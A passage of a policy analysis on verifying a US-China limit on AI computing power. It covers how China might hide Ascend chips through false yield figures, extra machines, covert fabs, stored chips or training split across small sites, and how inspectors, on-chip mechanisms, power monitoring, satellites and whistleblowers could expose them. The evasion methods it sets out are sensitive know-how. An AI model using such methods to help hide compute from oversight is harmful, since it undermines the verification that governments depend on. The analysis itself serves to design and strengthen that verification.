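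The main obstacle to checking yields is secrecy. Foundries guard their yield figures closely, and US officials could use SMIC's to judge how well export controls are working. An agreement could let inspectors check the figures without sharing them with other governments, but China would have to trust the inspectors not to leak them.

Memory records would provide a separate check on some chips. If all 143,000 packages were Ascend 950DTs, they would need 572,000 stacks of HBM. That is more than half the number Huawei needs for the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. Inspectors at CXMT would probably notice a gap of that size. The check would not work for the 950PR, which probably uses a type of memory common in phones. It would also miss dies that Huawei stored, until someone packaged them with memory.

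Inspecting everything that leaves the fab is the most direct check, but dies are small. At the thickness of an ordinary wafer, the 286,000 missing dies would weigh about 200 kg in total. According to Wasil and colleagues, the 1991 START I treaty provided for continuous monitoring at certain facilities, but it covered long-range missiles and bombers, and chip inspectors would need to look inside much smaller containers. SMIC's fabs also make other companies' chips, so inspectors would have many legitimate shipments to check.

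### Undeclared machines in a declared fab

Extra machines could produce more chips than a false yield figure could hide. In the earlier example, one immersion scanner supports about 3,000 wafers a month, or 36,000 a year. At a 35% yield, those wafers are enough for 900,000 Ascend 950s before assembly losses, more than six times the number hidden in the yield example.

This route also leaves far more evidence. A scanner weighs many tonnes, and the fab would need more etching, deposition and inspection machines to keep up with it. Baker suggests inspectors compare the building with its declared plans to find secret rooms, and watch for machines entering or undeclared chips leaving. The extra wafers would show up in purchases of blank wafers and photoresist.

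Wasil and colleagues suggest using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its output. This would make a large extra production line hard to hide, but the limit would be loose. If each wafer needs 60 exposures instead of 40, the same scanners make a third fewer wafers, so inspectors who didn't know the number of exposures couldn't tell whether a missing third of the output had been hidden or never made.

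An inspector who counted wafers in only one building could also miss work done in another. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track connects two of SMIC's fabs, so wafers can move between them during production. Inspectors would have to treat connected fabs as a single site, even if the buildings have different official addresses or owners.

A fully declared machine could also do undeclared work. A line declared as making car chips might spend part of its time making AI dies on the same scanners. Sensors that record each exposure would help detect this, because 7 nm-class wafers need many more exposures. Inspectors would probably want to install their own sensors, since Chinese engineers increasingly maintain and upgrade the machines themselves and could alter the built-in logs.

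### What carries over from nuclear accounting?

Nuclear inspectors already do a similar kind of stock-take. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors then check that

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

is close to zero. Anything left over is "material unaccounted for". It can mean theft or diversion, but it can also come from measurement errors and material stuck in pipes.

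With plutonium, as with chips, a small percentage error can hide an important quantity. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and inspectors can measure the flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits, and inspectors at a fab would have to do the same.

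Nuclear safeguards have a good record at declared sites. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never did. However, the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb.

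Governments responded to the Iraqi case by giving inspectors easier access to suspected sites, under agreements called Additional Protocols. Before that, the IAEA could request a special inspection, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. Inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), it learned of the sites mainly from national intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had special powers after the Gulf War.

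This history suggests that inspectors should worry more about undeclared fabs than about false figures from declared ones. But the comparison with uranium is weakest for the figures from declared fabs. Uranium doesn't disappear when a plant enriches it, so inspectors can check the plant's figures by weighing what goes in and what comes out. At a fab, they can predict how many dies are on a wafer but not how many of them work, so the fab can declare the right number of wafers and still give a false number of chips.

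Baker also notes that uranium-enrichment centrifuges scatter tiny particles that inspectors can collect and analyse, while AI has no obvious equivalent. Dies don't give off radiation either, so a detector at the gate could not find them as it might find plutonium.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in other ways. They can carry serial numbers, which a powder or liquid can't, and they become obsolete in a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. The supply chain for high-end chips is also more concentrated than the one for nuclear material and equipment, though Baker made this point in 2023, before China had its own substitutes for so many of the steps.

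The politics differ too. Comprehensive safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons, so neither the United States nor China has had to accept them. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match, because each side was checking a rival of similar power. They mostly worked, but Russia secretly developed a missile that one of them banned. The United States first accused Russia of this about five years after the work began. Baker thinks the United States probably discovered the violation before Russia gained a large advantage.

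A five-year delay would be much more serious for AI. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, 600 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

Baker concludes that inspectors could combine methods like these into a highly reliable system, with at least five layers of defence against large numbers of chips at undeclared sites. For China's own production, some of these layers would depend on each other. The Chinese government has influence over SMIC, CXMT, the packaging plants and the domestic makers of machines, so it could have them all submit matching false records. Foreign sales of photoresist, satellite images and other countries' intelligence would still be independent.

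### Could China hide a whole fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab can't make frontier AI chips today, because a fab capable of making them would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for the next few years. The claim is convincing for a fab that could rival SMIC, but less so for one making only the small number of chips that could break a strict agreement.

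The dies for the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier examples would take about 1,100 SMIC wafers at a 35% yield, or about 2,200 if a less experienced fab managed only 16.5%. Even 2,200 wafers is less than 200 a month for a year, and one scanner would be more than enough for that. The volume of work is therefore a weak reason to doubt that such a fab could exist.

A fab's complexity is a better reason to doubt that a state could hide one. Even a small fab needs at least one of every essential type of machine, though most may stand idle for much of the day. It also needs a cleanroom, very pure water, and a steady supply of gases and chemicals. Process engineers learn how to raise yields by studying many wafers, which a small fab doesn't have. The state could move experienced engineers from SMIC, but their colleagues might notice their absence.

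Power use would make a large fab conspicuous but might not reveal a small one. If each wafer took 1,500 kWh, a fab processing 3,000 a month would draw about 6 MW on average. A smaller fab would use more energy per wafer, because its cleanroom has to run all the time, however few wafers it processes. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 10 MW. They expect a covert fab to be larger and easier to find than a hidden data centre large enough to matter under the same limit. That may be true of the fab's buildings, supplies and staff, but not necessarily of its electricity use.

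The need for foreign machines is the strongest argument that China would struggle to hide chip production. To do without them, China would have to recreate at home a supply chain that is now spread around the world, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the American think tank IAPS. As long as a covert fab needs foreign machines and parts, the suppliers may have records of them. But those records don't always show where a machine is now, and China imported about 180 DUV scanners in four years. If China made its own scanners, this check would be even weaker.

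An agreement could partly solve this problem by requiring parties to declare their chipmaking machines as well as their chips, as Baker proposes. Inspectors would compare the list with foreign sales records and visit fabs to see whether the machines were there. A missing scanner would be much easier to investigate than a rumour about a secret building. However, the list would have to include machines at fabs that make older chips, since many of those fabs have suitable scanners.

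Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs would become feasible if the computing power needed for a violation fell far enough. They treat this as a future problem because detecting hidden data centres would become too difficult first. But the draft treaty's limit is already so low that 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed it in a month, so it is hard to rule out a small covert fab just because its output would be low. Such a fab would still cost more than cheating with a false yield figure or a stock of old chips.

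### Huawei-linked fabs

China has already built fabs whose owners or purpose were unclear. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, had warned its members about secret Huawei fabs operating under other companies' names. The association said Huawei had bought at least two plants and was building at least three more, with about $30 billion in state support. The association represents competitors of China's chip industry, so it had an interest in stricter controls.

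Later reporting supports the general picture. In May 2025, the Financial Times published satellite images of three sites in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen and linked them to Huawei. It reported that Huawei ran one of them, a production line for 7 nm-class phone and Ascend chips. The other two belonged to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, and SwaySure, a memory company.

Satellite images helped show where the buildings were and how quickly they had gone up, but reporters needed people who knew the industry to learn who controlled the companies, which process a fab would use and how many wafers it would make. Nuclear inspectors have also depended on outside tips to learn which sites deserved attention.

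Unclear ownership helped Huawei. SemiAnalysis says that export controls do not cover all of Huawei's fabs, so some of them could buy machines that a company under those controls could not. A supplier could record such a sale accurately and still not know who would benefit, as with Sophgo's orders from TSMC. Under an agreement, inspectors would need to register fabs by location and equipment, because a register of known chip companies would miss some fabs.

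These cases are mildly encouraging for inspectors. The public warning came in 2023, well before the fabs could make advanced chips in volume. When Nikkei Asia described two of the suspected sites more than two years later, neither was doing so yet. An agreement's inspectors could have visited both before volume production began.

But the known fabs are the ones that outsiders found, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed. Their owners were also trying to get around export controls, which doesn't require hiding a building from satellites. A state that wanted to deceive inspectors would have a stronger reason to hide the site. The evidence therefore suggests that outsiders can notice large fabs early but may take years to learn what they are for, which is a narrower conclusion than that covert fabs are infeasible.

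### Chips stored before an agreement

Chips made before an agreement begins may be easier to hide than new ones, because inspectors would have no earlier count to compare with the state's first declaration. Inspectors could visit declared data centres and match serial numbers with sales records, but those records would be incomplete, especially for smuggled chips and for Huawei chips sold within China.

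Estimates of China's current stock could be far off. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two separate analyses each put the stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The analysts were confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude, partly because they didn't know how much computing power Chinese firms rent remotely. The agreement between the analyses is somewhat reassuring, but both could have missed the same things.

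Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the rest of the median estimate is chips that left no public evidence. The range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about one and a half times Huawei's estimated output in 2026. China could leave hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents out of its declaration, and the total would still look plausible to outsiders.

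The most specific published estimate of what China could hide comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to put AI chips in data centres that both can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

A supplement to the scenario, on secret projects, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal started, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% confidence range, and it assumes that both countries act competently, the United States in enforcing the plan and China in getting around it.

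These small percentages represent a lot of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days, and 2.8 million could do it in about 25 hours. The secret Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000.

The range is also larger as a share of China's own chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the result as confidence that at least 98.5% of China's chips are monitored. That doesn't follow from an estimate that China could hide up to 1.4% of the world's computing power. If China had 10% of the world's total, for example, that 1.4% would be 14% of China's share, and inspectors would be monitoring only 86% of its chips.

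Plan A treats control over new chips as the easier part of the problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, both governments would tell the few factories that can make AI chips, including SMIC, to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. This would block unlicensed buyers, but the auditors would also need scrap counts and test results to catch a false yield figure. The 0.1% to 1.4% range excludes chips hidden this way because it covers only what China has when the deal begins.

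Critics have challenged the estimate from opposite directions. Some argue that the percentages matter less than the absolute amount of computing power. A secret project with a million or more H100-equivalents might have enough to build a superintelligence, even if the legal projects are much larger. It could also use the legal projects' research, which Plan A requires AI developers to publish.

According to the plan, computing power is a major driver of AI progress, so a secret project with much less of it would advance slowly. The plan is meant to have legal AI improve mainly through added chips, because a secret project can copy a published method but not a data centre. Astral Codex Ten reports its designers' estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how well the plan limits new algorithms, because a large discovery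 made openly could shorten the time for everyone.

Other critics think the danger is overstated, because if both governments feared AI enough to sign such a deal, they might not want to cheat. Another commenter replied that a state could fear AI and still gain from having a slightly stronger system than its rival. One of the sceptics put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%, but only if governments went further than Plan A and dismantled the supply chain for AI chips, and considers Plan A more vulnerable to secret projects.

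Chips also wear out. One of the sceptics suggests that most would fail after about five years of use, so a hidden stock would shrink unless the state could replace them. The state could get some replacements by reporting a false yield. In the earlier example, this would hide 54,000 H100-equivalents a year, about 11% of the 500,000 in the scenario's secret project. The project would need to replace about 20% a year, so the hidden chips would slow the decline but not stop it.

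## What could reveal a violation if the chip count is wrong?

Uncounted chips are useful only if someone runs them, which takes a building, electricity, cooling and staff. Any of these can reveal the chips, whichever factory made them. An operator can also break an agreement by using counted chips for prohibited work in a declared data centre. Checks on how chips are used can therefore make up for some errors in counting them, but many of these checks work only at sites that inspectors already know about.

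| Check | Does it work with Ascend chips? | Readiness | Can it find uncounted chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms built into chips | Only if Huawei and SMIC build them in | No working prototype of a secure meter | No, but a licence requirement could disable some |
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Yes | Available now | No |
| Power and network monitoring at declared sites | Yes, if adjusted for the type of chip | Rough versions available, unproven against a state that cheats | No |
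| Satellite search for data centres | Yes | Works best above about 10 MW | Yes |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Yes | In use, with an unknown success rate | Yes |

### Mechanisms built into the chip

An AI chip could in principle count its own operations, prove where it is, or stop working without a valid licence. Ansari compares three designs for the counting function:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors and holds an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence.
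- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which watches all the instructions and data that pass between the AI chip and the outside world.
- The performance counters that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a cheat, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and the chip's built-in software can access them.

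These circuits would take up little space. Ten thousand security blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the estimated 87 billion in an Ascend 910C. The difficulty is making them secure, and Ansari says the whole approach still needs research.

Huawei would design the mechanism for Ascend chips and SMIC would make it, so China would be building the check on its own compliance. Other parties would want to examine the design, which would be easier if Huawei used a published one. Ansari mentions two open-source designs for security processors, OpenTitan and Caliptra, that could serve as a starting point. Inspectors would then have to cut open sample dies and compare them with the agreed design. Even this might miss a change to the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which can alter how a circuit behaves without changing its layout.

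If SMIC hid working dies by reporting a false yield, a count would miss them, but they would still contain any licensing circuits built into the design, because a fab prints every die of a given design with the same masks. To make dies without the circuits, SMIC would need different masks and separate wafers. Inspectors could look for those wafers by opening one scrapped die from each of 299 wafers chosen at random. If 1% of wafers lacked the circuits, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a year's production of 40,000 wafers, that 1% would be enough for about 10,000 Ascend 950s before packaging losses.

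This works only if China cannot issue licences alone, so each licence would need approval from both sides. Each chip would also need a secret digital key to identify it. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main weak point in proposals for chips that report their location, because anyone who extracts it can make another device impersonate the chip. Huawei might not have to extract the keys if it installed them in the factory and kept copies.

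Location reports would also be less useful for Ascend than for Nvidia chips. To report its location, a chip answers signals from several servers, and the delay limits how far it can be from each one. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. These limits could show that an Nvidia chip sold to Malaysia had moved to Shanghai. But most Ascend chips are supposed to be in China, and inspectors would need to know whether a chip was in a declared building or in another one across town.

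None of this would cover existing Ascend chips unless inspectors could add something to them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. It would help only with chips that China handed over to be fitted with it.

### China's accusation against Nvidia

China has the same worry about American chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting in the summer of 2025 about "serious security issues" with its chips. The accusation concerned the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the quoted report gives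 no technical evidence that they did.

The accusation matters for an agreement even if it was false. Researchers want to build functions such as location tracking and remote shutdown into chips so that governments can check on each other. China described these two as security flaws when it thought an American company controlled them. The United States would have similar doubts about a mechanism designed by Huawei. A jointly designed device might be more acceptable, but each side would still worry that the other had hidden something in it.

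Ansari argues that such devices do not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That standard is more realistic when the adversary is a state, but someone has to visit the chips to look for the traces.

### Monitoring declared data centres from outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid much of this distrust by using their own equipment. The simplest method is to visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing this immediately. The method works the same way for Ascend and Nvidia chips, but it does not show what the chips are computing.

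Power meters and network sensors could give some evidence of a violation even if the chip count is wrong. Training a large model uses a lot of power steadily for weeks. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. But climate simulations and other scientific work can show a similar pattern of power use, and no published study has measured how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

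Software that also uses network traffic and activity inside the servers does better. Ansari reports that such classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the tests used data from a cooperative computing centre, where nobody was disguising the work. A state could disguise training by adding pauses, running other tasks alongside it or spreading it over several sites. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work from power readings alone would probably be difficult against a state.

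The same power reading can also correspond to different amounts of computing power, depending on the chip. By the estimates below, a 10 MW site has about 5,400 H100-equivalents if it uses Ascend 910Cs and about 10,000 if it uses H100s. A data centre that declared 910Cs but secretly installed H100s could therefore nearly double its computing power without using more electricity. Inspectors would have to check which chips are installed as well as how much power the site uses.

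Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The chips can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they can't easily join a larger training run, in which chips have to exchange large updates to the model. Scher and Thiergart think this limit would require only minor changes to existing technology.

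The rule would break up Huawei's Ascend supernodes, which connect up to 384 chips in the 910C version and up to 8,192 in the 950DT version, which Huawei announced in 2025. If the rule counted chips, it would also restrict Huawei more than Nvidia, because 128 Ascend 910Cs have the computing power of about 100 H100s, while 128 average Nvidia chips have that of about 500. China would probably insist on a limit based on computing power instead.

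The limit would have to be strict. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training between sites with links of only 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. If each of the 128 chips generated 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at 4 bytes each, their combined output would be about 4 megabits per second, so inspectors could still set a limit that allows text but not this kind of training. Images and video would need much more capacity, which would make them harder to separate from training traffic.

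Under another proposal, a data centre would keep a record of its work so that inspectors could repeat a sample and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart say this would require a computing facility that both sides trust. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the differences add up, so a facility checking work done on Ascend chips would probably need Ascend chips too, which Huawei would have to supply.

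### Searching for undeclared data centres

Satellites can search for data centres without permission from the country below. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site in his sample that drew more than 10 MW and missed all four that drew less: two of 0.5 MW, one of 1.2 MW and one of 3.2 MW.

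Four sites are too few to show that satellites can't find small data centres. A classifier that detects half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

They also give a physical reason to expect detection to get harder at around this size. Data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 m² but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower next to a small building is unusual. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites can use the same equipment as ordinary buildings.

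| H100-equivalents at the site | Power with H100s | Power with Ascend 910Cs | Typical cooling at an H100 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | about 18 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | about 1.8 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | about 0.18 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but China can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records could reveal sites with a high, constant load, but inspectors would depend on China's state-owned power companies for them. Factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also have similar loads, and the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

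Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody is trying to hide them, sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. If a state is hiding them, they think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

### Does Huawei's lower efficiency give a site away?

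Ascend chips need more electricity than Nvidia's H100 for the same computing power, which makes a hidden site easier to find. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a full CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, draws about 560 kW. It has the computing power of about 303 H100s, so it draws about 1.85 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1 kW for an H100 in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

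About 18 of these supernodes would draw 10 MW, the level above which Clymer's classifier found every site. Together they have the computing power of roughly 5,400 H100s, so their lower efficiency almost halves what a state could keep at one site below this level. The result doesn't depend much on the exact power estimate. It would be 6,700 H100-equivalents if each supernode drew 450 kW, and 4,500 if each drew 670 kW.

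This is of limited help to inspectors. At 40% utilisation, 5,400 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days. A state could also split its chips between sites. Ten thousand H100-equivalents of 910Cs would draw about 18 MW at one site, 9 MW at each of two sites, or less than 5 MW at each of four. The four sites could probably do without cooling towers.

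### Training across many small sites

Splitting chips between sites used to be a serious handicap for training, because the chips had to share their results constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, and compress the data the sites exchange.

Rahman simulated a developer who uses these methods to evade the draft treaty. The developer has ordinary internet connections, at most 16 H100-equivalents per site (the largest cluster that would not have to be registered), and up to two years for each training run.

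| Training run | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The number of sites rises much faster than the size of the run because combining results from many copies wastes computing power. The figures in the table allow for that loss, but not for small sites forcing the developer to choose a less efficient model size. After adjusting for both, Rahman estimates that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Distributed training is therefore much less efficient for competing with the largest developers than for exceeding a low limit. These results come from a simulator based on published experiments, most of them much smaller than the biggest runs in the table.

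A site with the computing power of 16 H100s would need about 20 Ascend 910Cs and draw about 30 kW, so a satellite would have little chance of recognising it. Inspectors could more easily look for the chip purchases, the payments or the people involved, and Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. But if SMIC made the chips, the purchase records would again be in China.

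Rahman also proposes requiring clusters with a lot of memory to register, even if their computing power is low. Memory limits the size of the model that a small site can train. This rule would be especially useful for Ascend, whose newer chips have a lot of memory for their computing power. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while Ascend 950DTs with the same computing power have about 4.6 terabytes. A registration threshold of 1.28 terabytes would cover a cluster of nine 950DTs, which has fewer than five H100-equivalents of computing power.

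### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People can reveal a project that satellites would miss, such as one spread over dozens of ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart say that whistleblower programmes and interviews "are likely to be effective" for many kinds of claim, including how a developer trains its models. They base this on precedent in other agreements, not on a measured success rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody can count the violations that were never discovered.

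A project's size also affects how likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. A project known to 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, while one known to 100 people would have less than a 10% chance. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower in China, where an employee who contacted foreign inspectors might be prosecuted for espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect small sites to leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people.

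Secrets have leaked from China's chip industry before. Journalists have obtained Huawei's internal production plans and learned about the secret EUV prototype in Shenzhen. But both projects involved many people and outside suppliers, and the prototype already existed when the news came out. A violation that takes a few days or weeks could be over before anyone talked. An informant's word alone would seldom convince other governments, and inspectors might have to judge the accusation without being able to see the site.

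### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments held several rounds of talks on AI in 2026. They agreed at a May summit in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. That gives China a reason to be careful about what it shares.

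The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

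Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At that summit, in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi again called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

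Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

None of these commitments limits computing power or requires anyone to count chips. Published accounts of the talks mention no offer by either government to open its fabs or data centres to the other. Either government could have offered this privately, but Trump's public opposition to regulation makes an early agreement on inspections unlikely. The incident channel would let a government ask about a suspicious site but would not give it the right to inspect the site.

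The draft treaty offers access to foreign AI chips as a reward for accepting monitoring, but Bessent's comments on trade also suggest that this reward may be worth less to China than it seems. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Access to Nvidia's newest chips would be a better offer, but the United States has so far refused to make it.
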